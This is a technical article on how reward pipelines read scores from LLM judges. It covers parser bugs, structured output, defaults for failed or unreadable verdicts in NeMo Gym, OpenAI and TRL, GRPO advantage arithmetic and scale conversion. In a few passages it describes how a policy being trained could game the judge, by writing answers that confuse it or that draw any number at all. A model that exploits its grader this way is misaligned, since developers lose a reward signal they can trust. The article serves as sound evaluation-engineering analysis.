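If the new readings are right, the old parser had lost about 44% of the positive verdicts. It must have failed on bold "no" verdicts too, but those came out as "no" anyway, so the visible errors all lowered the score. The overall score of 5.70% also gave little reason for suspicion, since a low score is plausible on a very hard benchmark. In training, the same bug would have withheld the reward from nearly half of the correct answers just because the judge put its verdict in bold.

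The repair also switched the parser from reading the text after the last "Judgement:" in the reply to reading the text after the first, which its description doesn't mention. If a judge writes a tentative verdict, then reconsiders and writes another, the parser now counts the tentative one. Ignoring capitals adds a second risk, because a phrase like "in my judgement: the answer is close" also matches. An automated reviewer, CodeRabbit, commented that the new code preserved the previous behaviour, and the project merged it the same day. There's no sign that this caused many misreadings on HLE, and the repair was clearly an improvement overall, but a test with two verdicts in one reply would have exposed the difference.

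The new pattern also doesn't cover every form of bold. If the judge puts the colon inside the bold text, two asterisks remain in front of the "yes", and whether the toolkit accepts that depends on how the next line of code compares the verdict.

Another approach is to have a language model find the answer wherever it appears in the response. MedVision, a benchmark in which models take measurements from medical images, officially counts an answer only if it is between special tags. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, this mixes up models that can't measure with models that ignore the format. A second language model therefore rereads every raw response, and the project produces both a strict and a tolerant version of each report. Comparing two parsers on the same text is useful even if neither is fully reliable, because their disagreements show which replies are worth reading.

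### Forcing the judge to fill in a form

The usual remedy is *structured output*, in which the judge fills in a fixed form, typically in JSON, a text format with named fields. The developer writes a schema that lists the fields and what each may contain. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims against databases, describes one of the most reliable ways to enforce the schema. Software turns it into a grammar and, before the model writes each token (a word or part of one), blocks every token that would break the grammar. The score is then in a named field, so the parser doesn't have to pick it out from other numbers. Such constraints can also speed up generation by 50%, according to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025).

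Asking for JSON in the prompt is a weaker safeguard. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON somewhere in their reply, but only a few consistently returned the JSON alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put stray spaces in the field names.

Enforcing an output schema can greatly reduce parse failures. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers and end each reply with a verdict. About 24% of the verdicts failed to parse because the reply reached the 4,096-token limit first. With a schema that required an explanation followed by a verdict, almost none failed. The 24% is probably higher than a typical developer would see, since Ayyagari had set the judge's reasoning budget to its minimum and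 attributes the long replies to the model repeating itself in loops. It's not obvious why the schema helped so much. It apparently made loops less likely, since a loop inside the explanation field would still have reached the limit.

Structured output can also replace probability-weighted scoring, in which a pipeline ignores the judge's written text and averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge gives it as the next token. This gives finer scores, but it assumes that every score is one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes testing this method on a judge that grades from 0 to 100 and writes one digit at a time. The method would have read an 85 as an 8, and the experiment's minimum score would then have rejected every response without raising an error. By the same logic, a 100 would become a 1. The researchers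 found the problem before scoring anything and switched to a schema, though they then got only round numbers.

Even the form of the reply is not always guaranteed. UK AISI's *Structured Output*, a guide to its evaluation software Inspect, warns that some models don't follow the strict setting, so code must still validate the reply. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested enforcement with three models on 115 items. Enforcement raised the share of replies with acceptable JSON by about 10 percentage points for two Gemini models but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

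### A valid form with the wrong score

A schema can limit the range of a score. An example from Transluce, which makes tools for studying AI behaviour, requires a whole number from 1 to 5 and a label of "pass" or "fail". This schema can't check whether the judge understood 5 as the best grade, or whether the number fits the explanation. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema barely changed the accuracy of the values.

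The distilabel documentation contains an example, apparently by accident, of ratings that contradict the judge's own explanation. The current version of distilabel offers structured output for the prompt from Cui and colleagues, and the documentation shows Llama 3.1 70B using it to rate the helpfulness of two answers to "How much is 2+2?". The judge rates "4" a 1 and "and a car" a 5, but in its explanation it gives "4" a 3, for "Correct", and "and a car" a 1, for "Severely Incorrect". The JSON is valid, both ratings are in range, and binarisation would choose "and a car".

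The judge itself wrote 1 and 5 in the ratings field, so no parser is at fault here. Part of the problem may be that it wrote the ratings before the explanations, so it had to choose the numbers before reasoning about the answers. The list of ratings also separates each number from the response it belongs to. It would be safer to use one record per response, with the explanation before the score.

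### Does the form make the judge worse?

Most studies of this question test mathematics, but Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, also tested judging. They had three small models rate 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The figures are rank correlations between these ratings and human ones, averaged over the four qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

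| Judge | Plain text requested | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.472 | 0.455 |

JSON helped the two weaker judges slightly and hurt the best one. Three small models and one set of prompts are too little evidence to predict how JSON will affect another judge, but these results count against the idea that it always makes judging worse.

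The results for mathematics conflict. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that open-weight models lost accuracy mainly from being asked for a format, even before it was enforced, while most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three open models on 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON barely reduced accuracy, but enforcing it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

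Some of the disagreement may come from parsing. In the maths test by Deng and colleagues, asking Qwen3-8B for JSON lowered its accuracy from 90.5% to 61.4%, but only 66.9% of its replies had the right format. If the malformed replies counted as wrong, the model solved about 92% of the problems for which it produced a readable answer. Enforcing the JSON format brought accuracy back to 90.6%. The model could still do the maths, but the code couldn't read many of its answers. Counting unreadable replies as wrong can therefore make a formatting failure look like a loss of ability.

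There is stronger evidence that a form does harm if it leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it could reason freely. Requiring valid JSON but no particular schema lowered this by 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Forcing the model to answer through a function call lowered accuracy to 10%, because in practice it filled in the arguments without writing out any reasoning. A judge whose form has only a score field may have the same problem. Ayyagari also used forced function calls for the Claude judges, but included a field for the explanation.

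Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating answering from formatting, for example by letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass. A judge could similarly write its assessment and score in plain text before a second call copies the score into a form. This adds a call per response, and the copying step is itself a parser that can pick the wrong number.

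## When no score can be read: defaults and failure records in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym

Even a good parser sometimes finds no score in the judge's reply, and sometimes there is no reply because the judge's server is down. NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning toolkit, has had written rules for both cases since mid-2026. A model's response gets no grade if the judge never answers. The other rule, which is much harder to defend, gives the response a grade even when the code can't read the judge's verdict.

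### Failed calls and unreadable replies

NVIDIA's guide uses the running example of training a model not to refuse harmless requests such as "How do I kill a Linux process?" After the model answers, the `verify` function sends the request and the answer to a judge. The judge writes an analysis and then, on a new line, `[[COMPLIED]]` or `[[REFUSED]]`. The code uses whichever label appears first and returns a reward of 1 for complying or 0 for refusing. If it finds neither label, it returns 0.5.

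Those rewards don't cover a call that fails because of a timeout, a rejected login or a server error. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, the guide as it stood in May 2026, had no section on such failures. By August, NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge* described a failed call as "a distinct outcome, not a wrong answer" and set out how to handle one:

1. A function called `call_judge` sends the request. It checks the server's status code before it tries to read the reply, so a rejected login shows up as a rejected login and not as a malformed reply.
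2. If anything goes wrong, the function raises a special error.
3. A wrapper around `verify` catches the error and returns a row with the tag `judge_failed`, the policy's response and a reward of 0.
4. The collection code sees the tag and writes the row to a separate failures file. It calculates the metrics from the main file only.

Developers can also protect custom judge calls this way, but they have to wrap only the call. If they wrap the whole grading function, an ordinary bug in it, such as a missing field in the prompt, ends up in the failures file as a judge failure.

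The other reason for the separate file is to avoid regenerating the policy's responses. Generating them takes most of the compute, and a bad API key or a rate limit when the judge runs shouldn't waste that work. NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* describes a command that sends only the failed cases back to the judge, using the stored responses, and merges the new grades with the old ones. The judge and its settings have to match the original run, or the merged metrics will mix two grading standards. The evaluation tool Inspect also re-runs only the samples that failed, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, and the service described in Mistral AI's *Retry failed records* retries failed records and reports how many it patched.

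The reward of 0 on the tagged row is harmless as long as all later code checks the tag, but a training loop that read only the reward would treat a server outage as a series of terrible answers. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference for the company's training library, lists a function that sets the loss weight of flagged samples to zero and returns how many there were. That is the right way to handle a failed judge call, provided other code sets the flag.

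The guide's example doesn't follow the new rule either. Its code catches failed calls itself and gives them 0.5, the same as an unreadable verdict. NVIDIA points this out and tells developers to handle the two cases separately in new code, but anyone who copies the example will still get the old behaviour. This does the most harm when the judge fails only occasionally, because the 0.5s then mix with real rewards.

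### Should the policy pay for an unreadable verdict?

The August documentation calls a judge's reply that arrives but can't be parsed "a legitimate wrong answer". The November guide calls it "a real score" and maps it to the reward for unclear verdicts, which is 0.5 in the guide's example. Both pages count the reply, but a wrong answer in that example earns 0. Neither page explains why the policy should lose reward because of something the judge wrote. NVIDIA leaves the handling of empty replies to each benchmark's developer.

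There is a reasonable case for the rule. A timeout usually gives no information about the response, but an unreadable verdict might, since a garbled or evasive answer can leave a judge unable to choose. Counting unreadable verdicts can also keep a policy from avoiding bad grades by writing answers that confuse the judge.

But the loophole closes only if the default is no higher than the lowest grade. In the example, a refusal gets 0, while the policy gets 0.5 if the judge's verdict can't be read. The judge has 1,024 tokens and gives its verdict last, so a refusal that led to a long enough analysis would get half the reward because the judge would run out of tokens before giving a verdict.

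The main objection is that many parse failures are the fault of the judge or the developer. NVIDIA's troubleshooting table lists labels that don't match the parser and reasoning text getting into the extracted reply. The bold verdicts that NeMo-Skills misread were the same kind of problem.

Unlike NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator records an unreadable score as NaN ("not a number"). NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* lists a token limit that is too low and a judge that ignores the format as common causes, neither of which means the policy answered wrongly. NaN is the better record because any ordinary sum that includes it is also NaN, so it can't be mistaken for a grade. Developers can still convert NaN to 0 later if they want to count failures that way, whereas they would need the original reply to tell whether a stored 0 was a failure.

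MedVision, the medical imaging benchmark, keeps more detail still. The language model that rereads each response after the strict parser has to quote the sentence where it found the answer. The pipeline then finds that sentence in the original response and reads the digits itself, so a number that the tested model never wrote can't get in. Each response ends up with one of four outcomes:

- The answer was in the expected format.
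- The answer was in another format.
- The response stated no answer.
- The outcome is undetermined, because the strict parser failed and the language model's output was unusable.

MedVision uses "no answer stated" for a failure of the tested model and "undetermined" for a failure of the pipeline. Both lower the model's success rate, but they are recorded separately, so readers can see how much of the shortfall comes from each. About 0.4% of responses are undetermined, or roughly 2,000 out of nearly 500,000. MedVision applies these labels to the tested models' answers, but they would work equally well for a judge's replies. A verdict in bold would then be treated differently from a reply with no verdict.

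### Default scores and markers in other tools

LLMJudge in OpenEnv, whose code Meta publishes, returns 0 when it finds no number, unless the developer sets another default. It returns only the score, so later code can't distinguish a judge that wrote "0" from one that wrote "I can't rate this". A developer could set the default to −1 and check for that value afterwards, because the code clamps only the scores it has extracted. Having the judge itself write −1 for answers it can't grade would be a bad idea, because the default pattern ignores the minus sign and LLMJudge would read "-1" as 1, the best possible score.

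OpenAI's *Graders* suggests such an instruction for OpenAI's own service, to return −1.0 when the inputs fail some condition. The service receives the score as a number, so it doesn't lose the sign, but it clips every score to the range the developer set. With a range of 0 to 1, as in the guide's example, the −1 becomes an ordinary 0. The service also uses 0 when the judge's output isn't a number and when a grader written in Python crashes. These failures therefore get the worst grade on a scale from 0 to 1 but a middle grade on a scale from −1 to 1.

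OpenAI at least records the errors separately. OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference for testing a grader, lists flags for a judge reply that didn't parse, a judge that refused, and a server error. During training, the service reports error counts and rates for each grader. The one-line status message in the example log in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a parse-error rate next to the average reward, which is a good place for it. These records help a developer notice the problem, but the policy still trains on the zeros.

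*llm judge* describes a cruder tool, which asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and assumes a 1 if it finds no digit in that range. It also cuts the judge off after 16 tokens, so if the judge begins with a sentence of explanation, the tool may well record the worst grade by accident.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, uses −1 as a marker, as MT-Bench does. According to Hugging Face's *Judges*, −1 means that judging failed, and the calling code has to handle it. If that code doesn't check for −1, the effect depends on the type of judge. A pass-or-fail judge normally returns 1 or 0, so −1 becomes a lower reward than the one for failing. A judge that compares two responses returns the list position of the better one, 0 or 1. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so code that uses the result to look up the winner counts every failed comparison as a win for the second response, without raising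 an error.

In TRL's GRPO code, a reward function can instead return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* then leaves that function out of the sample's reward. The option exists for runs that mix tasks, where a maths checker doesn't apply to an essay. But the trainer adds up the rewards from all functions, so returning `None` for an unreadable score is no safer than returning 0. Suppose a judge's score of 0.8 is added to a formatting bonus of 0.2. The response gets 1.0 if the code can read the judge's reply and 0.2 if it can't.

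### Two failures in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and all of them deserve 0.8. The parser reads six of the grades and fails on the other two, which get a default of 0. The mean is then 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.35. The six readable responses get an advantage of +0.58 each, and the two failures get −1.73 each. Training makes those two responses less likely, although they were as good as the rest. If the pipeline drops the two failures instead, six identical rewards remain, so every advantage is zero and there is no update, which is correct for eight equally good responses.

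A different default wouldn't have helped. With 0.5 in place of 0, the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73, and the same is true if the code reads a marker of −1 as a score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows and shrinks with the gap between the default and the real grade. If $k$ of $G$ responses get a default below the grade that all the others share, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{failed}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{readable}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

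The formula includes neither the grade nor the default, so even a default of 0.79 would do practically the same harm as 0. Each failure also gets a larger penalty when failures are rare, and a single failure in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65.

The size of the default matters if the division is switched off, which Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* allows. The two failed responses then each get −0.6 with a default of 0, about −0.23 with 0.5, and −1.35 if the code wrongly treats −1 as a score.

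### Why failures are rarely random

If parse failures hit every response with equal probability, they would mostly add noise. Call the probability of failure $f$, the deserved grade $r$ and the default $d$. The average recorded reward for such a response is $(1-f)r + fd$, which differs from the deserved grade by

$$f(d-r).$$

If the default is 0 and $f$ is the same for every response, all average rewards shrink by the same factor and the best response still has the highest average. The ranking can be wrong when some responses have a higher $f$ than others.

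In MedVision, the strict parser rejected 6.6% of responses in the detection task, 23.0% in the tumour task and 26.2% in the angle and distance task. It rejected 90.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's angle and distance responses. Llama-3.2-11B's success rate on tumours was 14.5% with the strict parser and 97.9% after the second reading. These parsers read models' answers rather than a judge's grades, but grades probably go missing just as unevenly. OpenAI lists samples that the grader can't handle among the usual causes of grading errors.

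This could happen with a judge in several ways. A long response tends to get a long assessment, which is more likely to reach the token limit before the score. An unusual response may get a hedged verdict in a format nobody planned for. A judge might assess a Spanish response in Spanish and write "Puntuación: 8", which a regex for "Score:" will miss.

Suppose grades go missing for 20% of long responses and 2% of short ones, and the default is 0. A short response that deserves 0.8 would then average 0.78, and a long one would have to deserve 0.98 to match it. Training would push the policy towards short answers even where long ones would serve users better. As fewer grades went missing, the average reward and coverage would both rise, which would look like progress on a dashboard.

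### Choosing what to record

The best choice depends on what scores the failed responses deserved, which is unknown. The table gives the advantage of the failed responses in four situations, each with two failures in a group of eight.

| What the pipeline uses for the two | All eight deserve 0.8 | All eight deserve 0.2 | The two deserve 0.2, the rest 0.8 | The two deserve 0.8, the rest 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
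| The real grade, after a successful retry | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| Zero | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Mid-scale (0.5) | −1.73 | 1.73 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| Mean of the six readable grades | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (discard) | no update | no update | no update | no update |

A default score of zero always penalizes responses whose scores can't be read, which is right only if those responses were bad. But it prevents the policy from gaining by confusing the judge.

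Whether a mid-scale default rewards or penalizes a response depends on the other scores in the group. A default of 0.5 is a penalty on an easy prompt, where most responses score 0.8, and a reward on a hard one, where most score 0.2. The policy would learn to avoid parse failures on easy prompts and cause them on hard ones.

If the pipeline replaces each missing grade with the mean of the readable ones, the responses without readable grades get an advantage of zero on every prompt. But the two filled-in values also reduce the standard deviation, so if the six readable grades differ, their advantages are about 15% too large. Discarding the two ungraded responses avoids this and also works with DPO, where the pipeline can build its pair from the graded responses.

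Discarding ungraded responses also introduces bias, because they get neither the penalty nor the reward they deserved. If the judge fails mostly on terrible responses, training does little to discourage the policy from writing them. I still expect this to do less damage than a wrong grade, but the damage grows with the share of failures.

Only a retry can recover the real grade. For failed calls, retrying introduces almost no bias, because an outage has little to do with the quality of the response. For unreadable replies, a retry will often return the same text, because NVIDIA's example sets the judge's temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness. The text can still change, since MedVision found that its language model's output varied between runs even without random sampling. But retrying until a reply parses favours short replies. If the judge writes more when it finds many faults,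 the reply that finally fits within the length limit may be a lenient one.

It makes more sense to change the cause of the failure, for example by raising the token limit or asking a second model to find the verdict in the saved reply. In GRPO training this has to happen quickly, because the update can't start until the whole group is graded. NeMo Gym's repair command is better suited to stored responses.

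A sensible order is to retry failed calls, try a more tolerant parser on unreadable replies, and discard whatever still has no score. The pipeline should save the text of every discarded case and count discards separately by language and response length, because an overall rate of 2% can hide a rate of 20% for long answers. Zero is still the right reward when the policy is clearly at fault. NeMo Gym's example, for instance, rightly gives 0 to an empty response without calling the judge.

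## Scale conversions, and a reversed sign at OpenAI

After the parser has read a grade correctly, the code still has to convert it to the scale that training expects. The conversion usually takes one line of arithmetic, and a mistake in that line affects every grade, not just the badly formatted ones. If higher grades are better, the correct formula is

$$x = \frac{\text{score} - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

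where min and max are the lowest and highest grades the judge may give. The worst grade becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

If lower numbers are better, the numerator has to be max − score instead. For example, when a judge ranks four responses and 1 means first place, the formula above would give the winner 0 and the last-placed response 1.

### Dividing by the wrong number

One shortcut is to divide each grade by the maximum without first subtracting the minimum. Grades from 1 to 5 then become 0.2 to 1, and grades from 1 to 10 become 0.1 to 1. The worst answer therefore scores twice as high on the 5-point scale, but this rarely matters when all the grades come from one scale.

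Scale conversion matters when a developer merges two datasets. Suppose one has grades from 1 to 5, the other has grades from 1 to 10, and the code divides everything by 10. A 5 out of 5 becomes 0.5 and a 6 out of 10 becomes 0.6, so a mediocre answer scores higher than a perfect one. Mapping the lowest grade on each scale to 0 and the highest to 1 gives the correct values, 1 and 0.56.

Clamping is an even worse substitute for the formula. In Meta's LLMJudge, the `normalize` option clamps scores to the range 0 to 1, so every grade from 1 to 10 becomes 1. A developer might expect an option with that name to convert the grades properly.

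LLMJudge still gives an unreadable reply its default score of 0, so the responses' rewards differ only by whether the judge's reply contained a number. Suppose the judge grades seven responses between 2 and 9, and its reply on an eighth contains no number. GRPO then gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, however good or bad they are. The policy would learn to write answers that make the judge reply with a number, whatever that number is.

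### The same judge on thirteen scales

Even the correct formula assumes that a judge means the same thing by 4 out of 5 as by 8 out of 10. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* by having GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen numeric ranges, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. After conversion to a common 0–100 scale, 14.2% of the grades from the other ranges differed from the 0–5 grade for the same response by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20.

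Rounding can't explain this for grades out of 10 or 100, because on a 100-point scale they are never more than 10 points from the nearest step on the 0–5 scale. Yet on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, 20% of the grades out of 10 differed by more than that. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten grades per response from each of 12 judges. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time.

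Unusual ranges caused much bigger differences. On a scale from 6 to 7, an average of 16.0% of grades differed from the 0–5 grades by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A likely reason is that judge models tend to give round numbers. If a judge gives a flawless answer a 7 on the second scale, the grade converts to 80 instead of 100.

On average, 19.9% of grades moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Developers most need a judge model for judgement tasks. If a pipeline has grades from several scales, it's safer to regrade everything on one of them, or at least to compare only responses graded on the same scale.

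### Rubrics with negative weights

A rubric reward needs a different conversion because it has no fixed minimum. The judge checks a response against a list of criteria, each with a weight, and the code combines the verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use this formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one gets exactly 1.

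Take the question about the First World War again, with this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A |
|---|---|---|
| Names three causes | 5 | not met |
| Gives the year as 1914 | 3 | not met |
| Is clearly written | 2 | met |
| Gives a false date | −4 | met |

Response A gets (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2. The lowest possible reward is −0.4, for an unclear answer with a false date and nothing else. The minimum varies by prompt. A rubric with one positive criterion worth 2 and one penalty of 6 can produce a reward of −3.

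GRPO works with negative rewards, but they cause problems in code that assumes a range from 0 to 1. If the code clamps at 0, response A gets the same reward as an answer that meets no criteria. The false date then lowers A's reward by only 0.2, half of the intended 0.4. A developer who needs rewards between 0 and 1 can use the linear formula with the rubric's actual minimum, which gives A about 0.14.

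Fallback defaults can also distort the reward. If the code records "not met" whenever it can't read a verdict, a response can lose points on a positive criterion or escape the penalty on a negative one. If the judge's verdict on A's false date were unreadable, A's reward would rise from −0.2 to 0.2. Rewording a criterion can cause a similar error. If someone rewrites the last one as "gives no false date" but keeps the weight of −4, the rubric penalises correct answers.

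Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. In all eight settings, this reduced the share of response pairs with identical rewards, and the resulting policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. But if a rubric mixes ratings with yes-or-no verdicts, the ratings must first be divided by 10. If the code skips that step, a rated criterion can count for ten times its intended weight.

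### Scores from the judge's probabilities

Pipelines that use probability-weighted scoring don't need a parser. They calculate the score as an expected value, in which each possible grade $s$ counts in proportion to its next-token probability $P(s)$:

$$E = \sum_s s \cdot P(s)$$

In an example from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), the judge gives a probability of 0.62 to a grade of 3 and 0.38 to a grade of 4. A parser would most likely record 3, but the expected value is 3.38. The finer score can separate responses that would otherwise tie.

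Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own choice when it compared two responses directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using expected values as scores reduced conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Equal scores counted as a conflict if the direct comparison had a winner, so some of this improvement comes from breaking ties.

They also used the method, with a 100-point scale, to choose DPO training pairs. Compared with ordinary 5-point grades, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.2 percentage points for a Llama model and 3.7 for a Qwen model. After correcting for answer length, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points.

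The formula printed in *TrustJudge* contains two scale errors, which may also be in the code. It converts 100-point scores to a 5-point scale by multiplying them by the ratio of the ranges, without adding an offset. If both scales start at 1, every converted score is 0.96 too low. A 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5, and a 1 becomes 0.04, which is below the bottom of the scale.

The formula also applies a softmax directly to the probabilities. A softmax turns a model's raw scores, its *logits*, into probabilities, so applying it to numbers that are already probabilities makes them more equal. In the example above, the three grades with almost no probability would each get about a sixth of the weight, making the result 3.07 instead of 3.38. Over a full 100-point scale, even a judge that put all its probability on 100 would produce a score of only about 51. Wang and colleagues write that they convert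 the probabilities to logits first, which would avoid this.

Expected values can be much better than written grades if the judge suits the method. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) compared the two with the same fine-tuned Mistral judge, and expected values raised its average correlation with reference grades from 0.521 to 0.617. The judge wrote a rationale first and ended it with a fixed phrase, so the code could locate where the score would start. An untrained version that gave its score without a rationale reached only 0.247.

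Girrbach and colleagues tested whether judges gave the better of two responses a higher score, using three kinds of score, and got mixed results. The figures are average accuracies over ten benchmarks.

| Judge | Written grade, 1–10 | Expected value, 0–10 | Probability of "yes, this is good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
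| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Expected values improved the first three judges and hurt all three Qwen models. In a separate test that ranked 22 responses per prompt, Qwen3 14B's expected values correlated with the reference ranking at −0.15, while its written grades correlated at 0.40. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is how Qwen models write the number 10.

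### When 10 starts with a 1

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), "10" is one token in Llama-3 but two in Qwen and Gemma, a "1" followed by a "0". With Qwen and Gemma, code that looks only at the first token of a score can't tell a 10 from a 1.

Suppose a judge rates a response as excellent, giving a probability of 0.6 to a grade of 10, 0.3 to a grade of 9 and 0.1 to a grade of 8. The table shows what different code would calculate.

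| How the code treats the 10 | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads it correctly | 9.5 |
| Counts it as a 1 | 4.1 |
| Leaves it out | 3.5 |
| Leaves it out and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1 | 8.75 |

In the second case, the score is too low by nine times the probability of a 10, so the error grows as the response gets better. If the judge is certain that one response deserves a 10 and another deserves an 8, the first scores 1 and the second scores 8, and binarisation would choose the second.

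This example is a calculation, and no documented training run has had this bug. The closest documented case is the 0–100 judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, where the researchers caught the problem in time.

The Qwen results in the table of judges look a lot like what happens when 10 is split into two tokens. The same three models did well when the code read their probability of "yes", so their probabilities contain useful information. But on JudgeBench, the better response got the higher expected value less than half the time for all three, and only 39% of the time for Qwen3 32B. Uninformative scores would be right about half the time, and scores that fall as quality rises would do worse. Llama's good results fit this explanation too, since its tokenizer keeps 10 as one token. Phi-4's would fit only if its tokenizer does the same. The prompts for written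 grades and expected values also differed, so tokens may not be the whole explanation. Repeating the test on a scale from 0 to 9 would show how much of the problem comes from the 10.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used expected values from Qwen2.5 models on a 1-to-5 scale. The 32-billion-parameter model's ratings of news summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings. The task was different, but the result suggests that expected values from a Qwen model can work when every grade is a single digit.

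Narayanan's code also has two safeguards. It checks that each grade from 1 to 5 is a single token and stops with an error if not. It also records the total probability the judge gives those five tokens, which was never below 0.9997. A low total would show that the judge was about to write something else, such as a space or an opening sentence. Both checks are necessary. On a scale from 1 to 10, if the 10 were split into two tokens, nearly all the probability would still be on valid digits, so only the token check would catch the problem.

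*Tokenization counts* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a single token for every number of up to three digits, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the same design in newer Llama models. Code that works with one of these judges can therefore fail when a developer switches to Qwen.

Decimals cause a milder version of the problem. As *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out, a judge may write 3.8 as three tokens, so the probability of the first "3" covers everything from 3.0 to 3.9. The simplest solution is a single-digit scale. If the scale has to include 10, the code can calculate the probability of that score by multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" comes next.

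### Which errors matter for which training method

Some of these errors have no effect on some training methods, which helps explain why they go unnoticed. The table assumes that DPO uses the highest-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The last column is for a reward model trained to predict the scores themselves, not just which response is preferred.

| Error | DPO pairs | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Reward model fitted to scores |
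|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (adds a constant) | none | none | none | predictions shift |
| Stretch (multiplies by a positive constant) | none | almost none | updates change size | predictions stretch |
| Clamp | arbitrary choices | differences disappear | differences disappear | differences disappear |
| Scales differ between prompts | none | almost none | some prompts count for more | learns which scale applied |
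| Scales differ within a prompt | some pairs swap | some advantages change sign | some advantages change sign | learns some wrong orders |
| Reversal | all pairs swap | all advantages change sign | all advantages change sign | prefers the worst responses |

A shift or stretch keeps the responses in the same order, so the DPO pairs don't change. But if a pipeline keeps only pairs whose scores differ by a minimum amount, a stretch can change which pairs it keeps. GRPO cancels both errors, except that the small constant many implementations add to the standard deviation starts to matter if the rewards become tiny. Without the division by the standard deviation, halving all the rewards halves the advantages, which makes any separate penalty for drifting from the original model relatively stronger.

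A reward model that learns from shifted or stretched scores still ranks responses correctly. The errors matter if later code applies a fixed cut-off, such as keeping only responses above 0.8, or adds the model's score to another reward.

Clamping gives all responses beyond the limit the same score. In DPO, the choice among them may then depend on something irrelevant, such as their order in the file. Both versions of GRPO give the tied responses equal advantages. A reward model learns to predict the limit for both good and excellent responses.

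If all responses to a prompt are graded on the same scale, comparisons between them are still correct even when other prompts use a different scale. DPO and ordinary GRPO use only those comparisons. But if the code divides all grades by 10, prompts graded from 1 to 5 get rewards that span only 0.4, compared with 0.9 for prompts graded from 1 to 10. If GRPO is run without dividing by the standard deviation, the 1-to-5 prompts then have less than half the influence. The problem is bigger for a reward model fitted to the scores, because it has to predict 0.5 for a perfect answer to one prompt and 1 for a perfect answer to another, so it learns to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

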